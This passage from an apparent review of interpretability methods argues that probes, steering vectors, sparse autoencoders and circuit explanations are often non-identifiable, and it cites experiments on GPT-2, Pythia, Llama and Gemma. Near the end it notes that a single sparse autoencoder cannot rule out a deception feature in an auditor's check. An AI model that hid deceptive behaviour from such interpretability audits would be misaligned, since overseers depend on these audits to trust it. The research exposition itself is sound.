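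The theorem leaves several things possible. Complete and linear methods give the right answer for linear models. The plain gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes in question are small enough. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model many times. If the output never changes faster than L times the feature, and the aim is to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

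1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

after n runs. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and for ten features it is about 20,000.

The network's behaviour is still identifiable despite the theorem, because the network determines how its output responds to income, and a user can test that response directly. An attribution reduces the network's behaviour to one number per feature, and many different responses produce the same number.

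### Probes in two dimensions and in many

If two units in a layer always agree on the training data, that data doesn't determine a probe's weights. Probes that fit the data equally well can make different predictions when the units disagree. Suppose every training activation has the form (t, t) and the label is positive when t is positive. A probe with direction (1, 0) reads the first unit and a probe with direction (0, 1) reads the second, so both give the score t. They classify every training example identically, as does any other probe whose two weights have a positive sum. On the activation (1, −1), the first probe gives +1 and the second gives −1.

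More examples on the line will not show which of several directions is responsible, and neither will a test set whose activations also lie on it. High accuracy on held-out data shows that the probe has learned a pattern that holds across that distribution, but the probe can still fail on a new one.

This can happen in a real layer even when the activations don't lie on a line. Let H be a matrix with one row for each of n training activations and one column for each of d units. A probe w gives the scores Hw. If u is a vector with Hu = 0, then w + u gives the same scores as w on every training example. When n is smaller than d, these vectors u form a space of at least d − n dimensions. With 1,000 examples from a layer of 4,096 units, at least 3,096 independent directions can be added to the probe without changing its scores on those examples.

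When the rows of H are linearly independent, as they typically are if there are fewer examples than units, Hw = y has a solution for every list of labels y, including labels assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the property. A test set helps, because a probe fitted to random labels will fail on new examples. But the weights remain ambiguous, and regularisation again removes the ambiguity only by convention.

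### Information that a layer encodes and information that a network uses

Suppose the rest of the network uses only the first unit in the two-unit layer. The probe (0, 1) is still perfectly accurate because the second unit encodes the property, even though the network doesn't use it. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this difference between what a layer encodes and what the network uses. Joshi and colleagues describe a less obvious case involving refusal, where an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations under study and whether the model refuses. Those activations would then predict refusal without causing it.

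Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed amnesic probing, which tests for use by deleting the property and watching the network's behaviour. The researcher trains a probe w and removes the part of each activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the step until no linear probe does better than chance. Finally, the researcher runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the network's predictions change, it probably used something that the procedure removed.

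Suppose the first probe in the two-unit layer has direction (0, 1). Removing this direction turns (t, t) into (t, 0). The output does not change, because it does not depend on the second unit. A researcher who stopped here would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the property. But a second probe can still read the property from the first unit. Removing that probe's direction too leaves (0, 0), and the output changes.

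The full procedure correctly shows that the network uses the information, but not which unit it reads. The procedure also cannot separate properties that vary together. If longer sentences always had a larger t, deleting sentiment would also delete sentence length, and either loss could have caused the change in output. Separating them requires activations in which one property changes while the other stays the same.

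### Contrast-consistent search

The probes so far had labels to learn from. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search to find what a language model "knows" without any labels. For each yes–no question, the researcher records one activation with the answer "yes" appended and another with the answer "no". A probe assigns these the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The training loss for the question is

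(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the probe for always giving a probability of one half. The hope is that truth is one of the few properties with this structure.

But the loss is zero whenever (p⁺, p⁻) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and each question can take either pair regardless of the others. Ten questions therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers with zero loss. One set is entirely correct, another is entirely wrong, and a third has "yes" exactly when the question has an even number of words. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used this argument to prove that arbitrary features satisfy the objective as well as knowledge does.

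Restricting the probe to be linear could in principle rule out some patterns, but when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling. If the search returns the true answers on one dataset, that is because truth happened to be easy to find in those activations, and the loss alone gives no reason to expect the same on the next dataset.

### Linear identifiability of representations

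Even when a probe finds a real and useful direction, another network with the same behaviour might represent the concept differently. For the last layer of a language model, we know exactly how much the representations can differ. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) consider a family of models that typically includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a model computes an embedding e(x) of the text so far, x, and has an unembedding u(y) for each possible next token y (a word or part of a word). The probability of y is proportional to exp(e(x)·u(y)).

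Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace every embedding e by Ae and every unembedding u by (Aᵀ)⁻¹u, the inverse transpose of A applied to u. Then

(Ae)·((Aᵀ)⁻¹u) = eᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹u = e·u

so all the predictions stay the same. One can also add the same vector c to every unembedding. This adds c·e(x) to every logit, which is the softmax freedom again.

Roeder and colleagues prove that, under a diversity condition, nothing else can happen to the embeddings. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens y and y′ is e(x)·(u(y) − u(y′)), so two models with the same predictions agree on this number. If the embeddings have d dimensions, choose d pairs of tokens and make their differences u(y) − u(y′) the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L̃ for the second. Then Lᵀe(x) = L̃ᵀẽ(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

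ẽ(x) = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ e(x)

The same matrix relates the two models' embeddings for every text. The diversity condition requires such pairs to exist, which is possible only with at least d + 1 tokens. Roeder and colleagues also report that the embeddings of separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

The model's predictions therefore determine any property of a concept direction that is the same for every choice of A. If a linear probe separates two groups of texts in one model, a transformed probe separates them in the other. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the two steps are also parallel in the other. The product of an embedding with a difference between two unembeddings is also the same in both models.

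A can change lengths and angles. For example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If A doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, they become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.88. A claim that two concepts are unrelated because their directions are orthogonal, or related because their cosine similarity is high, therefore depends on the network's coordinates, and may be true of one network but not of another with identical predictions.

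In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose the embeddings have three coordinates but the differences between unembeddings use only the first two. The third coordinate never affects a prediction, so it could be any function of the text. A probe might find a concept there in one model and nothing in an equivalent one. Marconato and colleagues show that only the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that contribute to their product must match, again up to a linear transformation. They then prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token distribution or in none of them. This may help explain why researchers find the same linear patterns in so many language models.

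These theorems apply only to the last layer of models that make exactly the same predictions. Earlier layers can vary more, because later layers can undo any invertible transformation, including a nonlinear one that would make a concept unreadable to a linear probe. Srinivas concludes that features are inherently arbitrary. The usual reply is that some activation functions make features more likely to line up with individual units, and that networks tend to represent concepts linearly. Srinivas accepts these observations but considers it risky to rely on structure that nobody designed into the network.

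Sometimes it is better to look for a subspace than for a single direction. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies a family of regression tasks in which the answer depends on the input only through a small subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, task t has the coefficients Uβ_t. For any rotation R, the basis UR with the coefficients Rᵀβ_t gives the same predictions, since URRᵀβ_t = Uβ_t. With enough variety among the tasks, the subspace is identifiable but its axes are not, so two analysts can choose different axes for the same subspace and fit the data equally well.

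### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a layer's activations to change a model's behaviour. They usually collect pairs of prompts that differ in a trait, such as formality, and subtract the mean activation for one group from the mean for the other. The resulting vector v is unique for a given set of prompts, and researchers can measure its effect on the output. The claim that v is the direction in which the model represents formality needs further evidence.

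In the two-unit layer, the means of the two classes differ by a multiple of (1, 1), so the steering vector points in that direction. If the rest of the network depends only on the first unit, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (1, 0) or (1, −5). Steering rules out (0, 1), which the probe could not do, but it leaves every vector whose first entry is 1.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that different vectors can steer a model in the same way. Adding a steering vector v to the activations with a small strength α changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves αJv unchanged.

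It is less clear that such vectors exist in real models. J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for all of them. Even for one prompt, there may be no exact nonzero solution, because J has more rows than columns. A model might have 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 activation dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J has many directions with almost no effect, but they estimate these from how little the activations vary over 200 prompts. They acknowledge that they have not verified that directions with little variation also have little effect. In the two-unit layer, the activations never vary along (1, −1), but a push in that direction changes the first unit and therefore the output.

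Their experiments covered five traits in two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector v and used classifiers to score the trait in the generated text. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in score was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared v with the direction in which the activations vary most. The cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores of the resulting texts differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. In a test with different kinds of prompts, however, the effect of the random vectors reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

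The logits show much larger differences. Adding a random vector as long as v shifted the next-token logits by 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering itself had, whereas a vector with Jv₀ = 0 would shift them by almost nothing. Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless take the logits as confirmation, because *replacing* v with a random vector shifted them more. The shift from adding was between 0.47 and 0.73 times the shift from replacing. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds a new one. If every direction had an equally large and unrelated effect, Pythagoras' theorem would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were all between 0.67 and 0.73, which is about what one would expect if the added vectors mattered as much as v.

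The size of the equivalence class depends on how error is measured. Many vectors may be interchangeable if the only test is a formality score, but far fewer may be if the test is the model's full set of predictions. Either way, a successful steering experiment does not show that the model represents the trait along v.

Better data can narrow the choice further. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Under stated assumptions, the method recovers the changes that vary independently in the data, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

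## Which features a model represents: sparse autoencoders

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have already chosen, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find out which properties a layer represents without choosing them first. Looking at the layer's individual units rarely reveals these properties, because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units, because each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and only a few features are active at once. If so, every activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and an SAE is an attempt to recover that list.

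### The training objective

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into m numbers z₁, …, z_m, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction d_i and adds up the results (plus a constant) to give a reconstruction x̂. The number of features m is often 16 to 64 times the number of units. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

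The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The directions must have length 1. Otherwise, doubling every direction and halving every z_i would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations.

Two SAEs that contain the same directions in a different order are equivalent, so researchers treat reordering as a harmless symmetry.

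### When sparsity makes the features unique

Without further assumptions, the data can't determine the features. Suppose that x = Az, where the entries of z are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. For any rotation R,

x = (AR⁻¹)(Rz)

and the entries of Rz are again independent and normal with the same variance. The features in A and those in AR⁻¹ therefore produce exactly the same distribution of activations. With two features, every angle of rotation gives another pair that fits.

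This argument depends on the normal distribution, which stays the same when rotated. But Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that assuming the features are independent and follow some other distribution does not make them identifiable if they can combine nonlinearly. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for disentanglement, the attempt to learn a separate coordinate for each factor that varies in the data. Joshi and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that recovering hidden variables without supervision is impossible unless one assumes additional structure.

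Sparsity is one such assumption. Let the columns of a matrix D be the feature directions, and suppose that two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, this is possible only if z = z′. The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, so the condition is

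spark(D) > 2k

The spark condition makes the code unique for a known dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that, with enough varied examples, it makes the dictionary unique too. Any other dictionary with the same number of features that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k features active at a time, must contain the same directions, though their order and scale may differ.

### Two colours and two shapes

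A small example shows what the theorem guarantees and where an SAE can still go wrong. Each input is either red or blue, and either a square or a circle. The four attributes are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and an input is the sum of its colour vector and its shape vector. A red square, for instance, is red + square.

Suppose each input is the sum of one of two colour directions and one of two shape directions, all orthogonal and of length 1. One dictionary could have a feature for each attribute, and another a feature for each combination, such as (red + square)/√2, which is scaled to length 1. Both have four features and reconstruct every input exactly. The single-attribute dictionary needs two features with activation 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. The combined dictionary needs one feature with activation √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. An SAE objective with an L1 penalty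 is therefore lower for the combinations, even though colour and shape are the simpler description. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has no L1 penalty, so its objective is the same for both dictionaries.

Now suppose that the training data contain no blue circles, and that the SAE has learned the other three combinations. We can write

blue + circle = (red + circle) + (blue + square) − (red + square)

and no other mixture of the three gives a blue circle. But this one needs a negative activation, which an SAE does not allow. The closest it can get is half a red circle plus half a blue square. The result is equally red and blue and equally square and round, and has a squared error of 1 on an input whose squared length is 2. The single-attribute dictionary reconstructs the blue circle exactly without having encountered one.

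The two exact dictionaries do not contradict Hillar and Sommer's theorem. The four attributes satisfy its spark condition, but the data are not varied enough, because colour and shape always have the same strength. If the strengths vary independently, the red squares fill a plane, and so do the inputs of each other combination. To reproduce a plane with two features at a time, a dictionary needs two directions in that plane. With four planes and only four directions, each direction must on average lie in two planes. None can lie in more than two, so each must lie where two planes intersect. The planes of red squares and red circles intersect along red, and the other intersections are along blue, square and circle, so these must be the four directions.

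The L1 penalty can still favour combinations. Suppose the SAE has room for eight features and an input is 3 red + 1 square. Using the two separate attributes gives a penalty of 4. Using the red-square feature for the part they share gives 1.41, plus 2 for the remaining red, or 3.41 in total. The theorem establishes which dictionaries of a given size fit exactly, not which has the lowest penalty.

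### Conditions that real activations may violate

Real activations may not meet several of the theorem's conditions. Nobody knows how many features a layer has or how many are active at once, and SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. The data may also contain too few combinations of active features, since an SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active, has more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations. Versions of the theorem differ in how many combinations they require, but two features that always occur together will be hard to separate under any of them.

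The spark condition fails when many features share a low-dimensional subspace. In GPT-2, for example, SAE features for the days of the week reconstruct activations that form a circle. If the seven days were seven directions in one plane, any three would be linearly dependent. The spark would then be at most 3, and the condition would hold only if no more than one feature were active at a time.

Even when the features are unique in principle, training may not find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 directions active on average. Any 100 of these directions are linearly independent, so the spark is 101, well above the 40 that the condition requires for 20 active features. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.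 When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The true features would have reconstructed these activations perfectly, so the three SAEs that failed had found a worse solution than the correct one. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance. Of these figures, a researcher studying a real network would have only the explained variance.

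### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

If a layer's activations determined its features and training reliably found them, two SAEs with different initial weights would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise their average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

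Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more SAEs increased the share of features that had a match, but slowly. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So unshared features are not necessarily noise, and a single SAE probably misses many features that a researcher would find meaningful.

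Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature came back. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had a feature with a similar decoder direction, and as unstable if at most 5 per cent did. The result depended strongly on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
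|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The SAE type with the most stable features gives the worst reconstruction, but JumpReLU is more stable than TopK at nearly the same reconstruction quality. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs.

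When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in a TopK SAE fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Sampling error should keep shrinking as the data grows, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. This leaves two possibilities, which seed experiments alone cannot distinguish. Some optima may have a lower loss than others, in which case the seeds disagree because training failed to find the best dictionary, as in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. Or the optima may have equal losses, in which case the dictionary is not identifiable.

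### Features that share a subspace

The unstable features in GPT-2 mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as a particular string of letters. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, taking four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

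Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways to divide up the same subspace. To test whether this could happen, they made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, eight of which were active at a time. Eighty of the features were generic directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs with different seeds almost always found the eighty generic features. Features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself. This is as expected from the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

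The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. The directions of the unstable features have an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. The subspace from one seed fits the unstable features of another well, but subspaces that cover more than half of the dimensions overlap a good deal by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE works almost as well on another, which is stronger evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

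Where it does, the subspace is identifiable and the individual features are not, as with the concept subspaces in regression tasks.

### SAEs of different sizes

The uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of the same size, but a researcher must also choose the size. Larger SAEs often split a feature into several. In one case, a feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, became three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. If splitting were all that happened, SAEs of different sizes would give coarser and finer versions of the same list of features.

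In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used GPT-2 Small and SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. To test for completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction should improve if a feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacks, and get worse if it duplicates information the smaller SAE already has.

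Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smallest SAE. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, so the smallest SAE had missed some information, not just represented it more coarsely.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one to test whether those features could be broken down. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to represent each original direction, often breaking it down sensibly. For example, it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent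 of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

We would expect this if large SAEs learn combinations such as "blue circle". However, the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the large SAE's feature directions. The experiment also doesn't show that "scientist" is any more basic to GPT-2 than "Einstein". Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and say they don't know whether such a list exists.

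In the same paper, two SAEs of the same size shared 94 per cent of their features, far more than Paulo and Belrose found. Paulo and Belrose point out that these SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. In their own experiments, larger dictionaries and TopK both reduced the overlap.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how easy its features are to describe. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. That model or another then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Accurate predictions might seem to show that the SAE has found something the network learned.

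Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else, another randomised the embeddings too, and a third was the model before any training. They scored 100 features from each SAE for interpretability. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random embedding.

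One possible explanation is that a random network scrambles its input but still tends to produce similar activations for the same word. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "trainers" or "papers", which a language model can easily describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, and some of these still had accurate descriptions.

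The features from the random networks correctly describe those networks' activations. It would be a mistake to claim that training produced them, and someone could make that mistake even if every SAE had a unique solution.

Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although their descriptions could still score highly. But stability doesn't prove that the features are the right ones. If a model represents two colours and two shapes, autoencoders trained from different seeds might all learn the same four colour-shape combinations instead of the separate colours and shapes.

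### SAEs with random features

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. In one baseline, the feature directions were random and stayed fixed, so training could change only when each feature was active. In a milder baseline, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

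The milder baseline did almost as well as ordinary SAEs. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the SAEs, and scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90. On a test of how well a single feature picks out a concept such as sentiment, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of causal editing, which tries to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

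However, these directions are not completely random, because training can still change them a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to where it started. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58 per cent and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the single-feature test score hardly changed, at 0.70 for both kinds of SAE at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues think that among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

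The milder baseline still casts doubt on the idea of a unique list of features. Suppose that training pulls one feature in each of two such SAEs towards the same direction, as far as the limit allows. If the features' starting points are unrelated, their similarity will be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for counting features as the same. The two SAEs should therefore have mostly different features but nearly the same scores.

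### More consistent dictionaries

One reply is that these experiments show the weaknesses of particular SAEs rather than a limit on what SAEs can do. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs and choose architectures that increase it. With suitable choices, they reached a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They also report that their measure tracked how well SAEs recovered the true features in artificial data, and that more consistent features had more similar descriptions.

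Their measure is an average similarity between matched features, so 0.80 does not mean that 80 per cent of the features were shared. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 70 per cent of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of one third. The figure therefore conflicts less with the results of Paulo and Belrose than it first appears to.

Other researchers build consistency into the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues describe methods that tie each feature to typical examples in the data, or order the features so that the first few must give a good reconstruction on their own. These rules allow fewer dictionaries, so the answer may be unique partly because of the rule, as with regularised probes.

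Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. But the training made some features less reproducible, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction.

Identifiability theorems offer firmer support, but only where their assumptions hold. For example, the theorem for sparse shift autoencoders requires concepts to change separately between paired texts. Ordinary SAEs learn from unpaired text, where nothing ensures that concepts change separately.

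### Useful dictionaries that are not canonical

Another reply is to stop expecting a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model really uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. When they used single features to classify texts in eight datasets, the best size varied across datasets.

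For many purposes, it doesn't matter that another seed would have given a different feature. If a feature helps to detect spam, or switching it off removes an unwanted behaviour, the researcher can test that directly.

A single SAE is not enough to support claims about everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. But an auditor who trained one SAE and found no feature for deception could not conclude that the model has none, since an SAE with a different seed or a larger dictionary might reveal one.

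## Counting every explanation of a small network

Training SAEs from several seeds produces different dictionaries, but it can't show how many equally good ones exist, because nobody can search them all. An exhaustive search is possible when a network has only a handful of neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks, exhaustively enumerated candidate explanations, and counted how many passed the field's own tests.

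They suspected that researchers take uniqueness for granted. As far as they know, no earlier paper on circuits states it as an assumption, but many refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour. (This is weak evidence, since an author may simply mean the circuit that a particular search returned.)

### Two strategies

A mechanistic explanation must specify an algorithm and where the network runs it. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding one. In the where-then-what strategy, the researcher looks for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. In the what-then-where strategy, which causal abstraction follows, the researcher proposes an algorithm and then tries to locate it in the network. Each step in either strategy could have several valid answers.

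Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, which makes 18 connections. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, including these two:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both formulas give the right output for every input, but their intermediate values differ. One computes whether at least one input is on and whether both are, while the other computes whether only A is on and whether only B is on.

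### The four searches

The circuit search goes through the network's subgraphs and runs each one as its own network, with every other neuron and connection removed. A circuit is perfect if it gives the right output on all the validation data.

The interpretation search looks for ways to read the neurons in each perfect circuit as logic gates, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer computes A + B. Its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. A cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The search keeps both readings and continues to the next layer with each. A reading is valid if applying the gate to the bits of the neurons that feed into it always gives the same bit as running the network and comparing the activation with the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues call this mapping consistency. The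 search always assigns 1 to the higher activations, so it doesn't count a gate and its negation as separate readings.

The algorithm search lists every formula made of AND, OR and negation that computes XOR and is shallow enough for the network. With a maximum depth of three, there are 56.

The mapping search tries to assign sets of neurons to the intermediate gates of one formula. A mapping is perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 for every gate, meaning the formula correctly predicts the result of every swap. Méloux and colleagues count only minimal mappings, excluding any mapping whose sets of neurons are contained in those of another.

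### Results for XOR

The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, out of 262,144 possible sets of connections. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the what-then-where strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only the two formulas above. Both fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 minimal mappings. So none of the four steps had a unique answer, even though every explanation counted had a perfect score.

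This network had unusually many mappings. A larger set of networks of the same size, trained on various gates, averaged about ten mappings for between two and three algorithms.

### Network size, tasks and training

Méloux and colleagues then varied the number of neurons in each hidden layer. As it increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, excluding networks where the search found nothing valid. A larger network has more candidate explanations, but the number of valid ones might have fallen if most of its neurons were idle. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

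Part of this growth comes from the larger number of candidate circuits. A network of width two has 10 connections and one of width five has 40, so the number of possible sets of connections rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. Larger circuits also have more neurons to interpret, and each neuron with two valid interpretations can double the number of explanations.

Networks that learned several tasks had fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three to compute between one and six gates at once, with the same two inputs and a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. This fits their expectation that a network with more to do uses its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare neurons to support alternative explanations.

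Adding random noise to the training inputs had a mixed effect:

| Average per network | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms that fit | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Total minimal mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 |

The changes in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Noise nearly halved the number of circuits but made each one much more ambiguous.

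Training the networks longer, so that they learned their gates better, did not make the explanations unique. The researchers normally stopped training at a loss of 0.001 per gate, and they also tried thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.000001. At 0.00001 or below, slightly fewer algorithms fitted, but the number of mappings per algorithm did not change. The number of circuits was lower only at the loosest threshold, 0.1. Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate without any training, and these also had several explanations.

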